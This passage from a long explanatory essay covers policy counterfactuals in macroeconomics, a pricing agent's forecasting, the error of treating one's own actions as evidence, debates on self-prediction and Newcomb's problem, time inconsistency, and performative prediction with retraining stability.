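The announcement lowers inflation immediately because people expect lower inflation next quarter, and the bank's rule then lowers the current rate.

The economist wants to know what an oil shock would do if the bank stopped responding to inflation and held its rate constant. Combining one oil shock with a surprise cut of 2.19 points and an announced cut of 1.10 points leaves the rate unchanged in both quarters. Adding up their effects gives inflation of 1.99 in the first quarter and 1.00 in the second. The model's equations give the same result when the rate is held constant. Second-quarter inflation is 1, from the first quarter's oil shock, and first-quarter inflation is 0.99 × 1 + 1 = 1.99.

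Sims and Zha had earlier proposed using a new surprise each quarter to hold the rate constant. In this example, their method gives inflation of only 1.47 in the first quarter. People still expect the bank to raise its rate next quarter under the old rule, and this expectation holds inflation down. McKay and Wolf avoid this by using only events from the first quarter, so that people expect the new path from the start.

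The general argument has the same form. Let x stand for the paths of inflation, output and anything else of interest over all future periods, z for the path of the instrument, and ν for all surprises and announcements. The economy then consists of two sets of equations:

- behaviour: H₁x + H₂z + H₃ε = 0
- the old rule: A₁x + A₂z + ν = 0

The new rule is B₁x + B₂z = 0. The first assumption means that the numbers in H₁, H₂ and H₃ stay the same when the rule changes. The steps are then:

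1. Estimate the paths that follow the shock ε under the old rule, x₀ and z₀.
2. Estimate the effects of each surprise and announcement on x and z, and collect them in two tables of numbers, R₁ and R₂.
3. Choose ν so that the combined paths obey the new rule: B₁(x₀ + R₁ν) + B₂(z₀ + R₂ν) = 0.
4. The forecast under the new rule is x₀ + R₁ν.

The combined paths satisfy the behaviour equations, because every path under the old rule does. They also satisfy the new rule, because step 3 requires it. If only one outcome satisfies both, the combined paths must be that outcome. The economist does not need to know the H's or even the old rule.

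Lucas's tax credit example meets both assumptions. If an economist had measured how investment responded to a surprise credit for this year alone and to the announcement of a credit for next year, they could add the two responses to correctly forecast the effect of a permanent credit.

Lucas's inflation example does not meet these assumptions. In his example, producers use prices to guess how demand has changed, and the policy affects how much they can learn from a price. McKay and Wolf name models of this kind as the main exception to their first assumption. Because of their second assumption, they also consider the method unsuitable for policies that change the economy's long-run position, such as a new inflation target.

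### What the method demands of the data

The example needed two kinds of policy shock because the oil shock lasted two quarters. In general, the method needs a different kind for every period in which the new rule would change the expected path. Economists have far fewer, so McKay and Wolf suggest choosing the mixture of available shocks that comes closest to obeying the new rule. They use two well-known series of US interest-rate shocks, one mostly short-lived and the other more gradual, to estimate how a shock to investment technology would have affected the economy under various rules. Their mixtures come close to obeying most of the rules, but not one that holds the interest rate constant. They also note that the investment shock was short-lived, and that studying a longer one would require evidence on longer-lasting policy changes.

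Approximating the rule closely does not guarantee a good forecast. In one of Fujiwara and Pagan's models, the method needs six kinds of policy shock to give an exact answer. With two kinds, it estimates the effects on inflation in the first two quarters as 0.24 and −0.22, but the correct effects are 0.49 and 0.23.

They accept the mathematics, but their main objection is that the method needs estimates of the effects of announcements, which they doubt anyone can recover from ordinary economic data. The inflation example has three kinds of shock (oil, surprises and announcements) but only two observed series, inflation and the interest rate. If the rate rises this quarter, the two series are not enough to tell whether the bank just decided on the rise or announced it last quarter. Fujiwara and Pagan show that a standard statistical method gives inflation effects of 0.30 in both quarters instead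 of 1.99 and 1.00. Adding output to the model does not solve the problem. Even with unlimited data, about a third of the variation in surprises and 91% of the variation in announcements would remain unexplained.

McKay and Wolf use outside records of when policy shocks happened, which can help. But Fujiwara and Pagan reply that this requires strong assumptions about how the records relate to the true shocks. For one of the two series, three ways of estimating the effect on inflation gave quite different results.

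They also question the first assumption, because a central bank's decision might affect confidence or lending directly as well as through the interest rate. When they change their example so that last quarter's surprise affects inflation directly, the method forecasts that inflation will fall by 6.49 and 7.56 after the oil shock. The correct answer is still a rise of 1.99 and 1.00.

*Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (October 2026) uses a version of the method and states further limits. It has three kinds of policy shock for an eight-quarter plan. The Federal Reserve seldom made pure announcements about future rates in the period studied, so the estimates for one of the three are very uncertain. The paper also does not establish when its forecasts would match those of a correct structural model.

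### A shop that announces some of its discounts

A shop can collect the necessary data much more easily than a central bank. Suppose that the pricing agent keeps the manager's lottery, with a discount one week in ten, but draws each week's price a week early. It also tosses a coin every week. If the coin lands heads, the agent puts up a sign with next week's price, and customers have learned that the signs are reliable. When a discount week follows a full-price week, the log now shows:

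| In the full-price week | Takings that week | Takings in the discount week | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sign | $1,000 | $1,050 | $1,025 |
| Sign for the coming discount | $600 | $1,330 | $965 |

If every other week is discounted and customers know it, every full-price week is like a week with a sign. The agent therefore correctly forecasts an average of $965 a week, without needing a theory of customers or even knowing that some of them are waiting. It can also use the same figures to forecast correctly for a discount every tenth week on a fixed schedule. Eight weeks at $1,000, one at $600 and one at $1,330 average $993.

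The coin toss matters for the same reason as the lottery. If the agent put up signs only before street festivals, it could not separate the effect of a sign from the effect of a festival. Because a coin toss decides when signs go up, customers also learn nothing from the absence of a sign.

Each announced discount used to gather this information costs the shop $120 in lost takings, and a full-price week with a sign announcing a discount comes up only about twice a year. In a real shop, where takings vary for many other reasons, the agent might need years of data or more frequent discounts. If customers were willing to wait more than a week, it would also need signs that announce discounts further ahead.

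The assumption of linearity fails in the shop because the 40 patient customers wait only when a discount is more likely than not. Without a sign, the chance of a discount next week is 10% and nobody waits. With a sign announcing one, the chance is 100% and all 40 wait. An agent that drew a straight line between these two cases would expect about 18 customers to wait if a fair coin decided the price, but none would. The forecast for alternating discounts avoids this problem because the signs put customers in the same position as the new policy would, so the agent does not need to interpolate.

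### When an AI agent could do the same

The shop example and McKay and Wolf's assumptions suggest when an AI agent could forecast the effects of a new policy without a structural model:

- People respond to the actions they expect from the agent, whether they learned of them from an announcement or from experience.
- They believe the agent's announcements.
- The agent times its surprises and announcements at random, and records them.
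- The log contains every kind of expectation that the new policy would create, or responses are close enough to linear for the agent to combine the cases it has.
- People still respond as they did when the agent collected the data.

An AI agent has an advantage over an economist on the third condition. Fujiwara and Pagan mainly object that economists have to infer past surprises and announcements from their effects. An agent that makes its own random draws can save them.

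Even with good records, an agent's estimates will contain errors, and those errors matter more when the agent uses the estimates to choose a policy. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* warns that a policymaker who treats estimates as exact will exploit any apparent opportunity, including those created only by estimation error. In the paper's simulations with announced policies, such a policymaker's shortfall from the best possible result was typically about three times that of one who allowed for uncertainty.

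The first condition is the hardest to check, because people can infer something from a rule that they can't infer from random actions. Suppose an agent plans to discount food whenever the stock is getting old. Customers who learn this rule may take a low price as a sign that the food is stale, and buy less of it. Because the discounts in the log were random, they were not a sign of stale food, so the agent would forecast too many sales however carefully it had recorded its announcements.

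## How an agent should treat its own actions when it forecasts

An agent should not treat its own choice of action as evidence about the world, because it made that choice using what it already knew. If it sets a low price on food, customers can take the price as a sign that the food is stale, but the agent should learn nothing about the food from having chosen the price. An agent that learned to forecast by watching someone else act may treat its own actions as evidence anyway, and its forecasts will then be wrong.

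### Seeing and doing

P(outcome | action) is the probability of an outcome when an observer sees someone take an action. P(outcome | do(action)) is the probability when an intervention sets the action, replacing its usual causes. The two differ if a hidden cause affects both the action and the outcome.

The shop whose manager discounted only during street festivals is a simple case. Anyone who sees a discount there can infer a festival and expect takings of $1,050. Setting a discount leaves the chance of a festival at one in ten, which is why average takings would be only $735. In general, if h is the hidden cause, a the action and o the outcome,

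- P(o | a) = Σ P(o | h, a) × P(h | a)
- P(o | do(a)) = Σ P(o | h, a) × P(h)

where Σ adds up the possible values of h. The first line lets the action count as evidence about the hidden cause, and the second does not.

### An imitator that convinces itself

An agent can also confuse seeing with doing when the action is its own. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. An agent learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, but the records leave out what the expert knew. The agent learns to forecast the expert perfectly. Before the expert acts, it gives each box a probability of one half, and once the expert opens the left box, it correctly expects a prize.

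The agent then has to take the expert's place without knowing where the prize is. Its model gives the expert an even chance of opening either box, so it picks at random and opens the left one. If it treats this as it would treat the expert's choice, it reasons that the expert opens the left box with probability 1 when the prize is there and 0 when it isn't:

P(prize on the left | left box opened) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

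Had it picked the right box, it would have been equally certain that the prize was on the right. In fact it will find the prize half the time. The correct calculation uses the agent's own chance of opening the left box, which is one half wherever the prize is:

P(prize on the left | do(open left box)) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½

The error can survive contact with the results. In another of the paper's examples, an agent chooses among five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows which is best plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The agent, which doesn't know, starts by giving each machine a 20% chance of being the best, and plays the third. Its confidence in that machine should then change as follows:

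| How the agent treats its own choice | After a loss | After a win |
|---|---|---|
| As evidence, like the expert's choice | 33% | 82% |
| As an intervention | 8% | 43% |

An agent that counts its own choice of a machine as evidence that the machine is best becomes more confident in it after losing on it. Choosing the third machine multiplies the odds that it is best, against any other machine, by six, because the agent would choose it 60% of the time if it were best and 10% if another were. Losing divides those odds by only three, because the chance of a loss is 25% if the machine is best and 75% if another is. Each loss on that machine therefore doubles the odds, so the agent could lose every time and grow more certain. Ortega and colleagues simulated three such agents for twenty rounds. Two settled on a wrong machine, and one of those played the same poor machine nineteen times. Three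 other agents, which treated their choices as interventions, were playing the best machine almost every time by the end.

Conditioning on one's own action is sometimes harmless. If the agent can see everything the expert based the choice on, such as where the prize is, its own action adds no false information. The same holds if nothing hidden affects both action and outcome, as when a shop's manager picks discount weeks at random. The error is also small if other observations soon reveal the hidden facts. And if opening a box caused the prize to be in it, the imitator's certainty would be correct. The expert's records would look the same in that case, so the agent needs to know what causes what and can't learn it from those records.

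Programs that treat an action as an input, and never as an event to predict, don't make the imitator's mistake. Most work in reinforcement learning takes this approach, though such a program could still misjudge discounts if it learned from the festival shop's log. Language models are more prone to the imitator's mistake, because they produce text by predicting it and then continue from what they produced. When a waiter writes that cheeseburgers are on the menu, the sentence is good evidence about the menu, because waiters usually know. If a model writes the same sentence as a guess, it is no evidence about the menu, but a model that learned only to predict text will continue as if it were.

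An expert who is present during training can correct this. At each step, the agent acts and the expert then reveals what they would have done. The agent's score depends on the probability it gave to the expert's choice. The episode continues from the agent's own action, so the agent learns that its own actions carry no information about what is hidden. A log can't replace the expert, because if the agent opens the right-hand box where the expert opened the left, the record doesn't show what would have followed. Another record that begins with the right-hand box may come from a game with the prize in a different place. A larger log has the same defect. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues considered the problem unsolved.

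They also warn against the shortcut of assuming a good result and asking what the expert would have done to get it. In the festival shop example, assuming takings of $1,050 means assuming there is a festival. The agent would therefore set a discount, and in the nine weeks out of ten with no festival, it would take $700.

### Can an agent predict the choice it is making?

The imitator began with a probability for its own action, which it took from a forecast of what the expert would do. Some philosophers think that an agent should not assign such probabilities while it is still deciding. Isaac Levi's slogan for this view is that deliberation crowds out prediction. Levi accepts that other people can predict the agent's choice, and that the agent can predict its own later choices.

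Wolfgang Spohn gave the simplest argument for the view in 1977. To decide, an agent needs to know what each option would lead to and how good that would be. It then takes the best option, regardless of how likely it was to choose that option. Since this probability doesn't affect the decision, there is no reason to assume the agent has one.

Spohn also argues that bets can't measure how likely an agent thinks it is to do something. Many theorists measure a person's probability for an event by the price they would accept for a bet on it. If someone thinks $90 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $200 if it rains, their probability of rain is 90/200, or 45%. Suppose an agent values doing B $4 more than doing A, and can pay $10 for a ticket that pays $15 if it does A. It should buy the ticket and do A, because the $5 gain is more than the $4 it loses by not doing B. A $4 ticket that pays $6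 has the same ratio of price to prize, but the gain is only $2, so the agent should refuse it and do B. Whether the agent should buy a ticket therefore depends on the gain, not on the ratio that is supposed to measure its probability.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, turns the betting idea into a longer argument:

1. Suppose that an agent prefers a to b and has a probability for choosing each.
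2. The probability of a is the highest price it would pay for a ticket worth $1 if it chooses a.
3. The agent can buy the ticket and also choose a, so it can't lose at any price up to $1. The probability of a is therefore 1, and the probability of b is 0.
4. An option that the agent is certain not to choose is not available to it.
5. Only the best options are therefore ever available, and the principles of rational choice never rule anything out.
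6. Those principles are supposed to rule out some available options, so the agent should not have the probabilities in step 1.

Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, objects to step 3 on the grounds that an agent can be willing to buy the ticket and choose *a* together without the ticket being worth $1 by itself. A driver behind a slow vehicle may want to change lanes and accelerate, but would be unwise to accelerate if unsure of changing lanes. Levi replies that an agent in control of both choices has no such doubt, and that an agent without control isn't deliberating.

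Rabinowicz accepts that bets can't measure these probabilities, since the offer of a bet gives the agent a new reason to act. But he blames the measuring method. Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* gives an example that involves no choice. Hájek is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would lie awake worrying about it and his confidence would drop. The bet would change the probability it was meant to measure, yet he plainly has a probability for falling asleep when nobody offers one.

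Hájek also rejects step 4, because a diner who is certain to order red wine is still able to order white. He adds that even an agent that is certain of choosing rationally may need time to work out which option is best, and until then it can think several of them possible. An agent that saw the answer at once would have nothing to deliberate about. Hájek replies to Spohn's simpler argument that probabilities express uncertainty, whether or not a decision uses them. Rabinowicz suggests that they also have a practical use, because they can help an agent spend less time considering options it is unlikely to choose.

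The philosopher James M. Joyce argued in 2002 that deliberation even requires such beliefs. As an agent comes to see A as the better option, it becomes more confident that it will decide on A, which helps bring the decision about. The belief is self-fulfilling, so the agent may hold it without prior evidence. But Joyce agrees with Levi that an agent must never treat its likelihood of doing A as a reason to do A. Liu and Price (2019) conclude in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* that the dispute is largely about words, since others would use the word "intention" for what Joyce calls a belief about one's decision. They point out that Joyce also lets a deliberating agent ignore evidence about what it is likely to do.

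Vavova's *Deliberation and prediction* compares two would-be marathon runners. The first has kept 30% of past exercise resolutions. The second has kept all of them but must win a place in a lottery, with a 30% chance. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. But the first runner would be wrong to treat giving up as bad luck in a draw, because giving up is up to the runner. The poor record is still useful for planning, for example as a reason to train with other people.

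Levi himself says that an agent could have probabilities for its own actions without contradicting itself, and calls them a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation. The disagreement therefore hardly affects how an agent should compare its options, but it matters more for what else the agent can forecast.

### Forecasts for each option, and one forecast overall

Suppose that a shop has a 20% chance of running out of stock next week at full price, and a 60% chance at a discount. A pricing agent can use these figures to choose a price without any view about which it will choose. But if a supplier asks how likely the shop is to run out, the answer has to weight the two:

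P(runs out) = 0.6 × P(discount) + 0.2 × P(full price)

If an outcome has a 60% chance with a discount and a 20% chance without one, and the agent has a 25% chance of setting a discount, its overall forecast should be 30%. Conversely, an overall forecast of 30% implies that the agent will set a discount with probability (0.3 − 0.2)/(0.6 − 0.2) = 25%, whether or not it meant to predict its own action.

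Levi and Spohn accept that a deliberating agent can't give an overall probability to anything that depends on its choice. Hájek thinks this counts against their view. If he were choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and his wife would worry only about Iraq, he could not, on their view, say how likely she was to worry. In practice, the agent could give the supplier both conditional forecasts, and the supplier could estimate the probability of each choice from the shop's past prices. Or the agent could decide first and forecast afterwards.

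An agent often can't evaluate its present options without predicting its later choices. In a game that Rabinowicz describes, the first player can stop at once, which gives both players 9. Otherwise, the second player can either end the game with 0 for both or give the first player the last move, which is a choice between 0 for both and 10 for both. Even if the second player is sure to give the move back, going on is worthwhile only if the first player is more than 90% likely to choose the 10. That should be easy to predict, since the first player has no reason to choose 0. Prediction is harder when the agent will later have a reason to depart from its plan.

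### When the public forecasts the policymaker

Economic policy involves both kinds of forecast. A government choosing a policy needs a forecast for each option, while the public needs an overall forecast of what the government will do. Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon objected to Lucas's method on these grounds in 1984. If people know that the government may change its rule, their behaviour under the old rule already allows for it, and an economist who ignores this misreads the data. If people gave the new rule no chance, and the government then adopts it on the economist's advice, they did not have rational expectations.

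Grossman responds by separating counterfactuals from forecasts and modelling the policymaker as someone who also makes choices, given targets and constraints. The economist then asks what would happen if something changed the government's aims or constraints, and its policy as a result, instead of asking what would happen if the policy changed for no reason. Advice still matters as one of the influences on the government. This approach makes better forecasts possible for someone observing both the government and the public, but a government deciding what to do still has to compare options.

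Ignoring the public's forecasts can also distort estimates from past data. Chemla and Hennessy, in *Equilibrium Counterfactuals*, study economists who treat a policy change as unexpected when people knew that it might come and that economists' work would guide it. The resulting estimates can be too high or too low, or even have the wrong sign. Suppose, in Lucas's tax credit example, that firms see a one-in-five chance each year of a one-year credit of 10%. When the credit arrives, the yearly cost of a $100 machine falls by $13.10. An economist who assumes the credit was a complete surprise calculates a fall of only $11.40, because firms would have had no reason to delay buying beforehand. Attributing the same rise in investment to this smaller fall, the economist overestimates firms' sensitivity to cost by about 15%.

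The problem is milder for routine decisions. In *Practical Policy Evaluation*, Kocherlakota considers a policymaker who makes one of many similar decisions, such as whether to move an interest rate by a quarter of a point, while the public looks ahead. Under fairly weak conditions, the policymaker can find the best response to the current situation using ordinary regressions on past data, because the data already reflect the public's expectations of such decisions. But choosing the best response each time can produce a worse result than following a fixed rule.

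### Why the best plan may not be the one that happens

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain. Suppose that building houses there is worth $3 million to their owners if the government protects them, that dams cost the government $10 million, and that unprotected houses would suffer $15 million of flood damage. The best plan is to build no dams, and if people believed the government would keep to it, nobody would build houses there. But once the houses exist, spending $10 million to prevent $15 million of damage is the better choice. People foresee this and build houses, the government builds the dams, and the country ends up $7 million worse off than with no houses and no dams.

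Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if each decision is the best one at the time, given what has already happened and given that later decisions will follow the same principle. To see why this can fail to produce the best result, let π₂ be the later policy, x₁ and x₂ the public's earlier and later decisions, and S the welfare of society. When the time comes to choose π₂, x₁ is in the past, and the policymaker chooses so that

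∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0

A policymaker who could fix π₂ at the start would also count its effect on x₁, through people's expectations. This adds another term to the left-hand side:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)]

The two choices agree only if this term is zero, which requires that people's earlier decisions either don't depend on the later policy or don't affect welfare. Otherwise, the choices can differ even if the policymaker considers the whole future correctly, because people have already made the earlier decisions by the time of the later choice.

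Their main application is inflation. Unemployment falls below its natural rate only if inflation is higher than people expected. Take a natural rate of 5%, and let each point of unexpected inflation lower unemployment by one point. Suppose that the government wants to minimise a cost equal to the square of inflation plus four times unemployment. Whatever people expect, its best choice in the current year is inflation of 2%. The costs are:

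| Government's choice | People expect 0% | People expect 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% inflation | 20 (unemployment 5%) | 28 (unemployment 7%) |
| 2% inflation | 16 (unemployment 3%) | 24 (unemployment 5%) |

People who understand the government's position will expect 2% inflation. The government then chooses 2%, and the loss is 24. A government that had to keep inflation at zero would have the same unemployment and a loss of only 20.

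Better forecasting wouldn't help, because the forecasts are already right. People expect 2% inflation and get it, and the government correctly predicts that a surprise cut in inflation would raise unemployment to 7%. Kydland and Prescott also considered a government that estimates how people behave, chooses the best policy on those estimates, and repeats the process as behaviour changes. In most of their examples, the government settled on the consistent policy, even though a better policy was available. In some, it never settled on a policy, and its attempts to stabilise the economy made the economy less stable.

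### Newcomb's problem in economics

The table has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, a well-known puzzle in decision theory. A person can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the person would take only that box. Otherwise, it left the box empty. Roman Frydman, Gerald O'Driscoll and Andrew Schotter applied the puzzle in 1982 to a government facing a public with rational expectations, and John Broome gave an economic version in 1989. The public corresponds to the predictor, and surprise inflation corresponds to the extra $1,000.

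Causal decision theory recommends the action that does most to bring about good results. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, gives its rule as

U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K)

where each K is a hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does, and u is the value of doing A if K is true. In the inflation case, K is what people already expect. The government can't change that now, and 2% inflation costs 4 less in either column, so causal decision theory recommends 2%.

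Evidential decision theory replaces P(K) with P(K | A), the probability of K given that the agent does A. Suppose that, whichever policy the government chooses, there is a 90% chance that people expected it. The average costs are then

- 0% inflation: 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 28 = 20.8
- 2% inflation: 0.9 × 24 + 0.1 × 16 = 23.2

Evidential decision theory therefore recommends 0%, and continues to do so as long as the public is right more than 75% of the time.

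Unlike the imitator's choice of box, the government's action is real evidence, because the government's habits and aims influence both its choice and people's expectations. The imitator lacked the knowledge that linked the expert's choice to the prize, so its own choices would match the prize only half the time. An evidential decision theorist who understood this would also put the probability at one half. Even when the two theories agree on every probability, they can disagree about whether a government should choose an action because it would be good news.

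Both theories recommend 0% inflation if the government can bind itself before people form their expectations, because its choice then causes those expectations. Causal decision theory may also recommend 0% if the government will face the same choice every year. Inflation of 2% gains the government 4 this year, but if people expect 2% from then on, it loses 4 in every later year. The later losses outweigh the gain for any government that gives each year more than half the weight of the year before.

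Levi doubts that Newcomb's problem is a genuine decision, for the same reason that he rejects self-prediction. The usual description gives the predictor's reliability as the chance that the agent acts as predicted. Suppose that the government does what people expect 90% of the time, whichever policy they expect, and that people expect 0% inflation only one year in ten. Then people expect 0% in only half of the years in which the government chooses it. The average loss from 0% rises to 24, against 23.9 for 2%, so 2% becomes the better choice under evidential decision theory. Comparing the policies therefore requires the probability of each prediction as well as the reliability figure, and together these imply an 18% chance that the government will choose 0%. According to Levi, a government that is still deciding should have no such probability. Rabinowicz would answer that evidential decision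 theory needs only the probability of each expectation given each policy, and that an agent may have those probabilities without the others.

In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, Joyce (2007) argues that Newcomb's problem is a real decision and a counterexample to evidential decision theory. He holds that deliberating agents are free to believe what they want about their own actions, and that the evidence they create this way can outweigh earlier correlations between actions and circumstances.

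Causal decision theory can also require an agent to predict its own choice. In a case known as Death in Damascus, a man can stay in his city or flee to another, and Death, a good predictor, is waiting in the city he expects the man to choose. The more the man inclines towards one city, the more likely it is that Death is there, and the better the other city looks. The probabilities P(K) in the causal rule depend on how likely the man thinks he is to flee, so he can't apply the rule without predicting himself. Hájek cites a proposal by Frank Arntzenius in which deliberation ends when these probabilities stop changing. If the two cities are alike in every other way, that happens when the man thinks he is equally likely to stay or flee.

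## Performative prediction: retraining on a world that responds

Oskar Morgenstern discussed a similar chase in 1928, in which Sherlock Holmes flees Professor Moriarty by train. If Holmes rides to Dover, Moriarty will be waiting there, so Holmes should get off at an earlier station. But Moriarty can foresee this too, which makes Dover safe again, and so on without end. Morgenstern saw the same problem in economic forecasting. People react to a published forecast, and if the forecaster revises it to allow for their reaction, they will react to the revision too.

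### Forecasts that come true after publication

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, showed that a published forecast of market prices can come true even when people react to it, and Herbert Simon showed the same for elections. Suppose a candidate would get 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Some supporters stay home when victory looks safe, so the candidate loses a quarter of a point for each point by which a published forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 60% then produces a result of 57.5%, and a forecast of 57.5% produces 58.1%. But a forecast of 58% comes true, because it is 8 points above 50% and so lowers the result by 2 points, from 60% to 58%.

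Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the general proof for forecasts that are a single number. Their proof considers the gap R(ŷ) − ŷ, where R(ŷ) is the outcome that follows if the forecaster publishes ŷ, and both numbers are between 0 and 1.

1. If ŷ is 0, the gap is zero or positive, because the outcome can't be below 0.
2. If ŷ is 1, the gap is zero or negative, because the outcome can't be above 1.
3. If R is continuous, so that the outcome never jumps when the forecast changes slightly, the gap can't pass from positive to negative without being zero somewhere.
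4. Where the gap is zero, R(ŷ) = ŷ and the forecast comes true.

Such a forecast is a fixed point of R. The proof fails if the outcome jumps as the forecast changes. Suppose that a newspaper prints the probability that Holmes will ride to Dover, and both Holmes and Moriarty read it. Moriarty waits at Dover if the figure is 50% or more and at the earlier station if it is lower, and Holmes goes to the other station. Holmes therefore gets off early after any forecast of 50% or more and rides to Dover after any lower one, so no forecast is right.

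Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may not be able to find it. Doing so requires knowing R, including how far people believe the forecast (Palacio-Vera, 2023, *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*). If voters react half as strongly as the forecaster thinks, a forecast of 58% produces a result of 59%, and the correct forecast would have been about 58.9%. In Palacio-Vera's model, people also learn from their errors. If many of them do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road, a correct public forecast is possible even if the forecaster doesn't know how far people believe it. If nearly everyone copies everyone else, as in a bank run, a forecast can come true just because people believe it. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) finds that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in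 an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

### Stable models and optimal models

Machine-learning teams face a related problem when their models make separate predictions for many people. If a bank's model predicts that a customer is likely to default on a loan, the bank may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that the bank might solve this by predicting default separately for each interest rate. Customers who learn how the model works may still change their finances to look safer, and the patterns in the old records would then no longer hold.

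Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), a team that included Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, set out a framework for such cases in the paper that gave performative prediction its name. Let θ now stand for the numbers inside the model. The distribution map D gives, for each θ, the distribution D(θ) of the data that result from deploying that model. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on a data point z, its performative risk is

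PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θ)

The model affects this risk through its loss on given data and through the data themselves, so a model can be the best in two senses. It is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on D(θ), the data its deployment produces. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, with each model judged on the data it produces.

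Their simplest example is a biased coin. Before each toss the model receives a sign X, either +1 or −1, and predicts that the probability of heads is 1/2 + θX. The true probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX. The term μX is the information the sign carries about the coin, and εθX is the effect of the prediction, which makes the side it favours more likely. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0.

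Let μ and ε both be 0.2. A model trained on tosses made before deployment has θ = 0.2 and predicts a 70% chance of heads when X is +1. Once the model is in use, the actual chance rises to 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.74. Retraining on the new tosses gives θ = 0.24, and the next two rounds give 0.248 and 0.2496. Each round replaces θ with μ + εθ, and the sequence approaches μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. At θ = 0.25, the model predicts 75%, heads come up 75% of the time, and retraining no longer changes θ.

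The performative risk works out as 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ². It is lowest at μ/(1 − 2ε), which is 1/3.

| Model | θ | Predicted chance of heads when X is +1 | Actual chance | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before deployment | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 1/3 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The optimal model's predictions are more extreme than the odds of the tosses they produce. A prediction of 76.7% would have a lower loss on those tosses, so a team that retrained the model on them would start moving it back towards 0.25. The model's risk is low because its extreme predictions push the coin further from even odds, which makes the tosses easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the term "steering" for lowering the loss in this way, by changing the world instead of learning about it.

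### When retraining settles down

Retraining settles down in the coin example because the predictions affect the coin only weakly. Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this, which depends on three numbers:

- **Sensitivity (ε).** If two models differ by a distance d, the data they produce differ by at most εd. The difference between two sets of data is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the points of one set to turn it into the other.
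- **Smoothness (β).** Moving a data point by a distance d changes the slope of the loss, as a function of θ, by at most βd.
- **Strong convexity (γ).** The loss curves upwards at least as sharply as the parabola γθ²/2. At a distance d from the minimum, its slope is therefore at least γd.

If ε is less than γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and each round of retraining multiplies the current model's distance from it by at most εβ/γ. With a factor of 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold. With a factor of 0.9, the same reduction takes 66 rounds.

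To see why, let G(θ) be the model that retraining produces from the data of θ, and compare two deployed models, θ and φ.

1. On the data from φ, the slope of the average loss is zero at G(φ), because G(φ) is the minimum.
2. The data from θ differ from these by at most ε|θ − φ|. On the data from θ, the slope at G(φ) is therefore at most βε|θ − φ|.
3. Because the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, the minimum on the data from θ can't be further from G(φ) than this slope divided by γ.
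4. That minimum is G(θ), so |G(θ) − G(φ)| ≤ (εβ/γ)|θ − φ|.

If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining brings any two models closer together. There can be at most one stable model, because retraining leaves a stable model unchanged and so couldn't bring two of them closer together. Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that one exists.

For a forecast of a single number with squared loss, β and γ are equal, so the condition is that changing the forecast by one point moves the outcome by less than one point. Suppose that in the election example each forecast point above 50% lowers the candidate's result by 1.5 points instead of a quarter of a point. A forecast of 54% would still come true, because it would lower the result from 60% to 54%. But a forecaster who starts at 55% and uses each result as the next forecast will publish 52.5%, then 56.3%, then 50.6%, getting further from 54% each time.

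Perdomo and colleagues showed that retraining can also fail if either of the other assumptions doesn't hold, however small the sensitivity is. Let the outcome be z = εθ:

- **Without strong convexity.** Suppose that the loss is zθ, with θ between −1 and 1. This is a straight line, so the best model is always at one end of the range. If θ is slightly positive, z is positive and the best model is −1. Once the team deploys that, z is negative and the best model is 1. Retraining alternates between the two forever.
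- **Without smoothness.** Suppose that the loss is θ²/2 + θ when z is positive and θ²/2 − θ when z is negative. The loss now has a proper minimum, but its slope jumps as z changes sign, so the best model jumps between −1 and 1 in the same way.

Even if a stable model exists above the threshold, it can be very hard to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that once εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game, which computer scientists think no efficient method can do. It also proves that any method that trains models on data from earlier ones needs exponentially many rounds in the worst case.

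### Retraining towards the worst model

Retraining can converge to a bad model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) presents a case in which the only stable model has the highest performative risk of any model. The loss is −βθz + γθ²/2, again with z = εθ.

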